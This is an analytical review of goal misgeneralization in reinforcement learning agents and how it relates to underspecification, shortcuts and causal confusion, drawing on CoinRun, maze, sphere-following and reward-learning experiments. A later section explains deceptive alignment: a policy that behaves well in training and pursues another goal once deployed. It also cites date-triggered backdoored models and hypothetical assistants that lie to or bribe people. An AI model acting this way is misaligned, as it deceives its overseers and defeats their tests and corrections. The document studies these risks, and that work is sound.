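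The maze shows the agent's competence more clearly than CoinRun does. An agent can get a long way through a CoinRun level just by tending to move right, but to reach a particular corner of an unfamiliar maze, it has to find a route.

In both games, the reward coincided with both a visible object and a position, and the agent learned to seek the position. Koch and colleagues suggest this happened because "go as far right as possible" is a simple rule for choosing actions. They did not test this suggestion further, but they did build another maze, with a yellow gem as the target, in which the agent could not use position to find the target and had to rely on color or shape.

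Agents can misgeneralize even when the association between cheese and corner is imperfect. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the maze, the cheese was usually in one corner but occasionally elsewhere. Agents trained in the standard way, on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, still misgeneralized when the exceptions were rare enough.

### Why neither case is reward misspecification

In both games, the designers wanted the agent to reach an object and rewarded it for doing so. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by whether the unintended behavior scores well. It does when the reward is misspecified, as with the program that paused Tetris. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it had been trained on because it ran past the coin.

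Examining the agent doesn't always reveal the difference. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level because the coin was always there. Training would have been almost identical and could have produced the same policy. But an agent that ran past a coin in the middle of the level would then be doing what earned the reward, and the fault would lie with the reward. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know what reward the agent would have received for behavior that never occurred in training.

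This can be hard to establish when the reward comes from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that would give advice on robbing a grocery store even though it was trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training. In the companion post, Shah and colleagues suggest asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the model's behavior is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise, it is specification gaming. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have scored the harmful answers high and others low, which leaves the case unresolved. In CoinRun and the maze, a computer program determines the reward, so it is clear what reward the agent would have received for reaching the coin or the cheese in any position.

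Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to learn that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't, since the training levels gave it no way to tell. They reply that the problem is exactly that training cannot identify the true reward, and that more realistic environments are likely to contain similar proxies. In the 2022 version, they describe this gap as underspecification, citing D'Amour and colleagues, and add that it makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable in these games if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behavior.

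## The view that these are names for one phenomenon

If underspecification makes goal misgeneralization possible and inductive bias determines whether it happens, "goal misgeneralization" may only be a new name for what D'Amour and colleagues had already described. A skeptic can make similar arguments from shortcut learning and causal confusion. On this view, all four names describe a model that fits its training data with a rule nobody intended, and people call that rule a "goal" when the model can move around an environment. The full argument is reconstructed here, mostly from papers that accept the new term.

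### What the term's originators concede

Langosco and colleagues concede that underspecification is present in their games, and Shah and colleagues also trace goal misgeneralization to underspecified feedback. Langosco and colleagues then compare their agents with supervised models that rely on unreliable features, and write that "both problems are a form of competent misgeneralization". This second concession does more damage to the case for a separate phenomenon, because competence is supposed to set goal misgeneralization apart.

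One possible objection is that some cases of goal misgeneralization aren't underspecified, because the training data favor the intended goal. In a simple game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which protect it but earn no reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, learned to favor shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting them at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so the training data contained the information it needed.

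This objection fails because the set F* defined by D'Amour and colleagues includes predictors that are close to the best, not only those that tie with it. A policy that overvalues shields does nearly as well as the best one while monsters are present. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same structure, but uses the set of policies within ε of the best average reward in place of F*.

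Shah and colleagues, however, call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures. For example, when they turned the visual input of their sphere-visiting agent upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent failed to generalize, but it was no longer pursuing any recognizable goal. They give goal misgeneralization its own name because coherent behavior can do more harm than random behavior.

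Langosco and colleagues make the stronger claim that goal misgeneralization is a "natural category" with distinct causes and distinct problems. The claim about causes is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which underspecification and inductive bias cause goal misgeneralization. The claim about problems doesn't depend on the claim about causes.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The skeptic can find better support in an appendix to the paper by Shah and colleagues, which reinterprets well-known failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. In one, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there wasn't. Shah and colleagues list its intended goal as "Detect wolves" and its misgeneralized goal as "Detect snow".

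They likewise describe the pneumonia classifier as having the goal of detecting the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues had used that classifier as an example of a shortcut, so the two papers use different names for the same error.

The same redescription works for any classifier that relies on a shortcut. If the classifier responds to some feature, one can say its goal is to detect that feature, and it will be good at this because it classifies by detecting that feature. For image classifiers, "goal misgeneralization" would then mean the same as "shortcut learning", and researchers would learn nothing new from the term.

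But the translation leaves out the condition that the model must already be capable of the intended task. For all the classifiers in the appendix, Shah and colleagues list the capability as "image feature detection", which is much less than the ability to tell a wolf from a husky. They don't report whether the snow detector could have learned the difference from a few more pictures. If it couldn't, it lacked a capability, and its failure was not goal misgeneralization by their definition.

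Langosco and colleagues avoid the difficulty by limiting their definition to reinforcement learning. They accept that goals are hard to separate from capabilities in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards. An agent can be right about one and wrong about the other. The wolf classifier doesn't have two such things to learn, so the skeptic's argument is weaker against this definition. The definition also excludes some cases Shah and colleagues most wanted to include, such as Gopher's unnecessary questions.

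### Causal confusion as the source

The most direct statement that these are the same phenomenon concerns causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* says that earlier researchers had studied causal confusion as a reason agents fail to learn goal-directed behavior at all, but that it can also make agents optimize for incorrect goals, "i.e. goal misgeneralization". Its example is CoinRun, where agents confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

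On this view, a causally confused agent attributes its reward to something that only accompanies the real cause. If that something is easier to learn than the cause, the agent will tend to seek it, and will keep seeking it when the two no longer occur together. Goal misgeneralization is then a direct consequence of causal confusion.

A related argument is that a reward, being a single number, conveys little information about the task. The same rewards are therefore compatible with many tasks, and an agent may learn the wrong one. A richer description of the task, for example in ordinary language, might make this mistake less likely.

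Both arguments need a broad sense of "causal confusion". The original sense concerned an expert's actions, and CoinRun has no expert. A less obvious difference concerns interventions. The imitator in the driving example only watched the brake light and never found out what happens when someone sets it independently. The CoinRun agent acts for itself and has run to the end of the level thousands of times. In the training levels, doing so does bring about the reward, because the coin is there. Moving the coin would expose the error, but the agent has no way to move it.

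The agent has learned a relationship that holds in its training levels but depends on something the designers later change, so it need not be mistaken about cause and effect in those levels. Researchers now often call this causal confusion, but the term then covers almost any reliance on a spurious correlation. This broad usage makes the claim that these are names for one phenomenon easier to defend but less informative.

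Causal confusion can also produce either a capability failure or a goal failure. A system that misunderstands its environment may make bad predictions and act incompetently, like the car that doesn't start braking. If it is confused about what earns reward, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. This supports treating causal confusion as one source of goal misgeneralization rather than another name for it.

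### When the learned reward is wrong

Tien and colleagues provide experimental evidence that causal confusion can produce a wrong objective. They call this failure reward misidentification, which occurs when a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but leads to poor behavior once a policy optimizes it.

The researchers used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and added random actions to it to produce attempts of varying quality. A program then compared pairs of attempts and marked the one with more true reward as better. A neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

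| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate of policy trained on learned reward | Success rate of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed even though they optimized the learned reward well. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. This policy averaged 45.0 points under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4. The learned reward had picked up a slight correlation between speed and success in the training data.

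In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favored a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are the same as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Five centimeters behind the mouth, the distance is 5 but the signed difference is −5, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth itself. The robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

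This closely resembles the CoinRun failure. In both cases, a system received accurate feedback, passed an i.i.d. test, and then competently pursued something nobody wanted. Tien and colleagues nevertheless distinguish the two. They write that goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is present throughout training, whereas their policies never received it. In their experiments the error arises when the system learns the reward, while in CoinRun the reward is correct and the error arises when the agent learns from it.

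Whether that distinction holds depends on the definition of goal misgeneralization. Under the reinforcement learning definition, the spinning robot is not goal misgeneralization, because it scores well on the reward that trained it. For the policy, this is a case of reward misspecification. But Shah and colleagues apply their definition to any learning system, and one of their examples has the same form as reward misidentification. In it, an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user named Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night.

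Alice's true weights on cost, number of stops and night travel are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. Both sets of weights explain why she once chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4. Those flights score −10 and −12 under her weights, and 9 and 1 under the assistant's. Now suppose the choice is between a nonstop day flight costing 4 and a nonstop night flight costing 8. These score −4 and −11 under Alice's weights, so she would take the day flight. They score 4 and 10 under the assistant's, so it books the more expensive night flight.

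Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. If they are right, the fact that the robots learned in two stages is a weak reason to exclude them. This is the skeptic's best evidence that the boundary between the terms depends on which part of a system one counts as the learner.

The separate steps also show how easily the older terms apply together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion* describes another test of learned rewards, in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its destination and stops, still water is correlated with success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. Mistaking still water for the goal is causal confusion. On a version of the task with lava, policies trained by the standard method averaged a return of 8.70 across five random seeds,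 with a standard deviation of 12.83, and this dependence on the seed is a sign of underspecification. The paper attributes such differences mainly to how often the learned reward favored the spurious goal.

### Color, shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues also anticipated the idea that a model can generalize well toward the wrong thing. They describe the failures of image classifiers as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", not as a failure to learn or to generalize at all. Tests with conflicting cues, such as an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, show which cue a network uses.

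Langosco and colleagues ran essentially the same test on an agent, using the maze in which position gave no clue to the target. During training, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems, so the classification depends on what people intended, as it does with shortcuts.

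Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the original program shrank its images for the agent, lines became invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The 89 percent figure therefore doesn't cleanly measure a preference for color. In a simpler maze they built to remove this difference, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

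The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Computers store a yellow pixel as high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Only agents that relied on the green channel would be drawn to a green line. The apparent preference for shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel. In a further test on black backgrounds, agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the gem and a red line.

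This is close to the seed test that D'Amour and colleagues ran on image classifiers, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the changing preferences to underspecification. Agents that were equally good at the training task had different "goals" because of the seed. A skeptic would say that the older term, underspecification, already explains everything of interest here.

The experiment also supports a reply to this view. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each agent's preferences separately from its capabilities, using average episode length to measure capability. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. With the green line, agents mostly kept their skill and differed in what they approached. With a blue line, some lost their skill as well. A single success rate would not have distinguished these outcomes. The researchers separated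 them because goal misgeneralization is defined as a changed preference with an intact capability.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides newer evidence for both sides. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, some on two goals in succession, and then offered each agent a choice between two objects. Shape tended to influence the choices more than color, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. They attribute this to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which researchers studying shortcuts also use to explain the preferences of image classifiers.

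But the choices were also coherent. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent, and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should choose A about 73 percent of the time. An agent with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) would not have fitted this model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the rest. Training had not required this consistency, because each agent had learned to approach a single rewarded object at a time.

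A skeptic could answer that a detector would produce the same pattern. An agent that approaches whatever most resembles its training target will rank objects consistently without any further goal. Brown and Young's model works much like this, since training on one object raises the value of others according to their similarity to it. Coherent choices therefore show that the agents did not break down in the new mazes, but not that they had anything more than a learned measure of resemblance.

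### Morgan's Canon

The remaining argument is that researchers should be cautious in interpreting behavior. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in color, which was surprising because rats see color poorly. To prevent such mistakes, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 that researchers should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher psychological process if a lower one will do, a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. Geirhos and colleagues adapt it for machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a model with high-level abilities for anything that "can be adequately explained by shortcut learning".

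A skeptic can extend this warning to goal misgeneralization, which had no name when the warning was written. Pursuing a goal sounds like a higher process than following a cue, so by this argument researchers should prefer "the agent moves right" to "the agent wants to reach the end of the level".

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports the simpler description. They made the wall at the end of the CoinRun levels permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. If the agent had a single goal of reaching the end, that part and the part that chooses actions should both have favored stopping there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts had learned different proxies.

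The Canon gives only limited grounds for rejecting the term. It is meant to prevent people from assuming that a successful model has learned the intended ability, and anyone who diagnoses goal misgeneralization already rejects that assumption. The definitions also make no claims about psychology. Shah and colleagues state that a model needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. Finally, the Canon permits a higher-level explanation when the lower one is inadequate. "Moves right" may be enough to explain the behavior in CoinRun, but a fixed preference for two directions would not explain how an agent finds the upper right corner of an unfamiliar maze, because the agent must sometimes move away from the corner to get around a wall.

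Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they liken goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning but say that it emphasizes "shortcut *reward functions*, rather than shortcut policies". A policy specifies an action for every situation, while a reward function such as "reach the corner" specifies only what counts as success. If we assume the agent is competent, though, we can use the reward function to predict its route through untested mazes. The skeptic can correctly reply that "detect snow" also predicts a classifier's answers to new photographs, but it predicts one answer at a time, whereas the description of the maze agent predicts a whole sequence of actions, including detours that make sense only because of where they lead.

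## The view that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a distinct failure

Researchers who defend the term "goal misgeneralization" accept that the CoinRun and maze agents failed to generalize. They argue that some systems that fail to generalize still competently pursue a result nobody wanted, and that this kind of failure deserves its own name because it can do more damage than a loss of competence.

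### A subset of robustness failures

A model is robust if it keeps performing well on inputs unlike its training data. When someone on a web forum asked how inner alignment differed from robustness, Hubinger answered that inner alignment was one type of robustness problem and that he didn't mean the term to cover all of them. He gave a narrow reading of the term and a wide one. The narrow reading, from the 2019 paper, applies to learned optimizers and concerns which objective the network's internal search optimizes for.

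The wide reading divides robustness into competence and intent. A self-driving car trained in sunny weather fails in competence if it misses a red light in the snow and crashes on the way to the right address, and in intent if it drives skillfully through the snow to the wrong address. Hubinger found this reading reasonable too, and thought an agent in a maze could fail in intent even if it wasn't obviously running a search.

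In Hubinger's wider scheme, a robust system needs capability robustness, meaning that it does well at whatever it appears to pursue. It also needs objective robustness, meaning that what it appears to pursue matches its training objective. In systems that use search, inner alignment is one way to secure objective robustness. The term "goal misgeneralization" replaced "objective robustness failure", so it covers failures of inner alignment and similar failures in systems that don't search, but not failures of capability robustness.

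Shah and colleagues similarly treat goal misgeneralization as a specific kind of robustness failure. They say distribution shift, underspecification and spurious correlations describe the general robustness problem, which includes every case where a model behaves badly, even at random. Goal misgeneralization requires the behavior to stay coherent. On this view, D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification is correct and applies to the maze agent, but it doesn't predict whether a failing agent will wander or head for the corner.

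Langosco and colleagues support their claim that goal misgeneralization is a natural category by comparing it with adversarial failures, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model. Researchers study adversarial failures separately from other failures on out-of-distribution data. The comparison is imperfect because adversarial failures, unlike ordinary ones, result from an attacker searching for them.

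### The agent that followed a bad guide

The best evidence for the view comes from the sphere-visiting agent, which was built for another purpose. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could learn a task by watching someone else do it. They trained it in simulated worlds with bumpy ground, obstacles and colored spheres. In each episode, the agent had to visit the spheres in a secret cyclic order, in either direction. Five spheres have 24 possible cyclic orders, and two of them earn reward, so a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

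An agent always earns +1 for the first sphere it enters, then +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each incorrect one. During training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but an additional training signal taught it to predict the bot's location. It learned to follow the bot and then to repeat the route alone. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

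Bhoopchand and colleagues also had the bot demonstrate an incorrect route and then leave. The agent followed the route and kept repeating it alone. They called this "objective misgeneralisation" and thought it unsurprising, since every expert in the agent's training had been near-perfect.

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent with several partners that stayed for the whole episode, using five spheres and 100 random seeds for each partner. They report that the agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. When paired with the anti-expert, which always went to an incorrect next sphere, the agent scored far worse than a random policy. Following the anti-expert led to a large negative total, while doing nothing or acting at random usually earned 0 or 1.

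The total kept falling because of the scoring rules. An agent that follows the anti-expert through ten spheres earns 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. Following the expert through ten spheres would earn 10. When the same agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck and stopped losing points because it entered no more spheres.

The agent could observe these penalties, and each one was evidence that its partner was unreliable. The agent also had little to lose by trying something else. After a mistake, the sphere just entered counts as the first in a new sequence, and the order can continue in either direction, so two of the other four spheres are correct. The anti-expert always chose a wrong one, but picking one of the four at random would have been right half the time.

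An agent that has merely lost its skills should do about as well as chance or as an agent that does nothing. If it scores far below both while still getting around obstacles and keeping up with a partner, that is good evidence that it kept its skills and used them to pursue another goal. It is weaker evidence that the agent could have done what its designers intended. The intended response to the anti-expert was to leave it and explore, but the agent may never have learned to explore, since it could not solve the task when Bhoopchand and colleagues left the bot out.

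Shah and colleagues list the agent's capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent, but not exploring. The case therefore fits their definition less cleanly than it fits the reinforcement learning definition, which doesn't require a capability for the intended goal.

### The argument from greater harm

Langosco and colleagues argue that incapable agents pose only a risk of accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can reach "arbitrarily bad states". An agent in a simulated game can do little harm either way, so the argument depends on what the same failure would do in a system with more influence.

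Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange social life for a user, Alice, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant came to pursue restaurant meetings instead of meetings wherever she preferred. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry at a Thai restaurant. She says she would rather not get sick, and it tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. The assistant uses its understanding of her objection to overcome it, whereas one that had simply broken down might book nothing.

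The absence of a pandemic is an example of what Shah and colleagues call a fixed feature, something that stays the same throughout training. Cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war are others. Developers can't vary every fixed feature in advance, and a learned goal might depend on any of them.

The scheduler is hypothetical, as is a more extreme example in which a programming system seeks people's approval for its code and steals billions of dollars to bribe them. Shah and colleagues call that story "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their real examples to display goal misgeneralization, so these examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

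### A planner with a biased reward model

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that separating goal failures from capability failures is useful in practice because an improvement that reduces capability failures can make goal failures worse. They consider an agent that plans using two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state *s* from the current state and an action *a*. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward *r* for a state.

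The agent chooses what to do by generating many possible sequences of actions. It uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards the reward model predicts along the way, and favors the sequences with the highest totals. PlaNet, an existing agent, works roughly like this.

Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong states. Suppose a planner of this kind played the sphere game with the anti-expert, and its reward model predicted +1 for every sphere its partner entered. With a poor transition model, the planner might follow its partner through two spheres before getting lost, for a predicted reward of 2 and a true reward of 1 − 1 = 0. With a better one, it might keep up for ten spheres, for a predicted reward of 10 and a true reward of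 1 − 9 = −8.

Something similar can happen to a classifier. If a classifier that relies on snow sometimes fails to detect it, it will correctly label a few huskies photographed in snow by accident. Making it better at detecting snow would remove those successes. But that improves the shortcut itself, while a planner's transition model contains no information about reward and would serve the intended goal equally well. Developers therefore have good reason to improve the transition model, and may not realize that they are making the failure worse.

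The argument is clearest for agents that keep the two models separate. The CoinRun agent did not, and because its two parts had learned different proxies, it was not simply planning toward one learned reward. Ngo and colleagues extend the argument to any policy that consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They cite networks that learned to predict the results of their actions, or to plan routes, without a built-in model for doing so. They wrote that it was an open question how far existing networks choose their behavior this way. The argument establishes that greater competence could make a goal failure worse, but only experiments can show how often it does.

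### Behaving well in training on purpose

The planner in the sphere game would reveal its mistake as soon as its partner went wrong, but a more capable system might have a reason to hide one. Shah and colleagues compare two such systems. A1 does what its designers intend. A2 pursues some other goal but understands that its designers will penalize it for acting against their intentions. Both behave the same way in training, so even a reward that favors only the intended behavior cannot determine which one training produces.

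Ngo and colleagues explain how training could leave A2's goal in place. Suppose training rewards action *a*, but the policy plans with a learned reward function that favors *b*. A short-sighted policy takes *b* immediately, and training adjusts its parameters until it takes *a* instead. A policy that plans further ahead takes *a* throughout training, which avoids the adjustment, and switches to *b* afterwards.

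In an invented example, the learned reward function gives 1 for each *b* and 0 for each *a*. If the short-sighted policy takes *b* five times before training corrects it, it collects 5. The far-sighted policy collects nothing during training, but collects 1,000 if it then takes *b* 1,000 times in deployment. Good behavior in training also makes people more likely to trust the system and deploy it. And because the wrong goal led to the rewarded behavior, training may reinforce that goal. Ngo and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment".

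The policy needs a goal that extends beyond the end of training and some way to tell training from deployment. It also needs situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is a machine learning system and what its supervisors want to see. In a later version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of questions testing this knowledge. GPT-4 also judged without error whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data.

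Deceptive alignment would require these abilities, but they are not examples of it. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. Since the researchers trained the models to behave this way deliberately, the result is evidence that such behavior can persist, but not that it arises by itself.

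One photograph of a wolf on grass is enough to reveal a snow detector's error, because the detector has no representation of its training and nothing to gain by waiting. A system like A2 might recognize the photograph as a test and give the answer its designers wanted. The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend depend on a model responding to a test input as it would to the same input in use, a condition that deceptive alignment would violate.

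Passing a test and misbehaving afterwards doesn't always require planning, however. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behavior while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterwards. Evolution can produce this by repeatedly removing the organisms that fail the test. A system that plans could do it the first time, without earlier failures.

Nothing suggests that the maze agent or the sphere agent could reason about its training, so neither resembled A2. The deceptive-model argument is a strong reason to distinguish snow detectors from systems that have wrong goals and situational awareness, but a much weaker reason to group the maze agent with those systems.

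### Testing the claim

The argument from greater harm understates how much harm incompetence can do. A car that misses a red light can kill people even when it is heading for the right address. The harm a failure does depends partly on what the system controls, whether or not the system is pursuing a goal.

Coherent pursuit of the wrong goal can also be fairly harmless. The CoinRun agent still collected many of the coins it was not pursuing, because they lay in its path. The sphere agent did so badly because the researchers gave it a partner that led it to the wrong sphere every time.

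A defender of this view can accept both points and still argue that coherence widens the range of possible outcomes, and that the worst of them are the concern. In the sphere game, the agent lost far more points by following the anti-expert than it could have lost by standing still, since an agent that is stuck loses no further points. An agent that followed the anti-expert more skillfully would have lost points even faster.

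Coherence also comes in degrees. Shah and colleagues found that their shield-collecting agent fell in the middle of a spectrum, favoring shields too much but still collecting some apples. On difficult terrain, the sphere agent could still follow its partner but no longer remembered the route. Ngo and colleagues expect that a policy may learn several goals, including some intended ones, which interact in complicated ways. Commenting on Hubinger's scheme, Shah expected no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness, and preferred to separate them less.

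The distinction is still useful despite borderline cases, because Mikulik's two axes, capability and alignment, were continuous from the start, and a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. But borderline cases make it harder to maintain that goal misgeneralization is a category with natural boundaries, especially since the formal test by Langosco and colleagues gives a probability that an agent is goal-directed rather than a yes-or-no answer.

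The objection about causes is harder to answer. Bhoopchand and colleagues attributed the sphere agent's failure to the lack of bad experts in its training data, much as one would attribute the snow detector's failure to the lack of wolves on grass. But a shared dangerous consequence may justify giving a group of failures its own name, even if the group has no distinct cause. For example, engineers need to know whether rust has jammed a valve open or shut, even though the cause is the same.

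One cause that Langosco and colleagues identify, training varied enough to give the agent robust skills, separates goal misgeneralization from a breakdown. But it doesn't explain why the agent uses those skills to pursue the proxy, and the causes they give for that also explain shortcuts.

Hubinger's narrow reading would give this failure a distinct cause, an internal search aimed at the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues dropped the search requirement so that their definitions would cover agents that may not search. Their definitions therefore leave out the clearest candidate for a mechanism that an image classifier that detects snow lacks.

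## The view that the names answer different questions

On a third view, the four terms are compatible because people can use each to answer a different question about a failure. A term that leaves out the mechanism can still be useful for describing something else about the failure. Similarly, an accident investigator might report that the road was icy, the wheels locked and the car hit a wall, all of which describe the same accident.

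On this view, underspecification concerns whether the same training pipeline could have produced a model that scores just as well but behaves differently. Shortcut learning and causal confusion concern what the model learned, such as which cue it relies on and whether that cue is the cause or only something correlated with it. Goal misgeneralization concerns whether the model breaks down when conditions change or competently pursues a different goal.

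### Which parts researchers have stated

This scheme is a reconstruction from several papers, each of which supports part of it. D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification as a property of a pipeline, not of any one model it returns. They also write that shortcut learning "can be a symptom of ambiguity in model specification", which treats it as a possible result of underspecification. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts as "one particular group of decision rules", which makes them part of the trained model. They use a separate term, shortcut opportunities, for the dataset features that make such rules possible.

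Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a model does in the test setting. They acknowledge that this framing doesn't predict which of two goals training will produce, only that either is possible.

The weakest part of this view is its grouping of causal confusion with shortcut learning. The original account of causal confusion also involved a feedback loop, in which the model's actions change what it sees next, so the term describes how people use the model as well as what it learned.

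If the names answer different questions, several should often fit the same failure, and each should sometimes apply without the others. Two games in which agents collected more than they needed are useful tests.

### Too many keys and too many shields

In Keys and Chests, a maze game built by Langosco and colleagues, an agent picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

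The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, and left chests unopened.

The ordinary detours reduce the agent's return only slightly. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward that arrives 50 steps late keeps about 95 percent of its value (0.999⁵⁰). Chasing the displayed keys reduces the return much more, because the agent never gets the remaining rewards.

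The other game, which Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, is the one where an agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. A monster that hits a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't just outrun them. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

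Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. They discarded the best and worst seeds and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Only the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected excess shields. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters had gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Every agent had trained for at least 3 billion steps and had stopped improving, so unfinished training does not explain the excess shields.

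Every reward in CoinRun came from touching a coin beside the end wall, so a person studying a record of training could not tell whether the coin or the wall brought the reward. In the other two games, they could tell which objects brought reward, because picking up a shield or a key never earned any.

But the learning algorithm makes actions more likely when higher totals follow them; it doesn't infer from the record what the designers rewarded. While monsters are around, picking up a shield leads to higher totals because it can prevent a loss. The data can therefore identify the reward but do little to distinguish a policy that always prefers shields from one that prefers them only near monsters.

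### Six cases and four names

The table applies the four names to six failures. If a verdict comes from a paper, the cell cites that paper. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| Case | Underspecification | Shortcut | Causal confusion | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent that runs past the coin | Yes (Langosco and colleagues): seeking the coin and going right earn the same in training | Yes: going right works on all levels of the training kind | Only in the broad sense: going right did bring reward in training | Yes (Langosco and colleagues): it plays skillfully but earns little |
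| Driving model that relies on the brake light | Unclear: the light may or may not add information | Yes: it predicts recorded driving well but drives badly | Yes, the original example: it treats an effect of braking as the cause | No: the car fails to brake and pursues nothing else |
| Program that pauses Tetris | No: the objective itself favors pausing | Yes (Geirhos and colleagues) | No: pausing does prevent a loss | No: pausing scores well |
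| Skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgical ink | No (D'Amour and colleagues): the problem is structural | Yes: it works only while the ink is there | Only in the broad sense: the ink is an effect of a doctor's judgment | Yes (Shah and colleagues), but the reinforcement learning definition doesn't cover it |
| Keys and Chests agent that collects spare keys | Yes: overvaluing keys costs little in training | Yes: the habit works while keys are scarce | No: chests do require keys | Yes (Langosco and colleagues) |
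| Monster Gridworld agent that collects spare shields | Yes: overvaluing shields costs little in training | Yes: the habit works while monsters are present | No: shields do prevent losses | Yes, to a degree (Shah and colleagues) |

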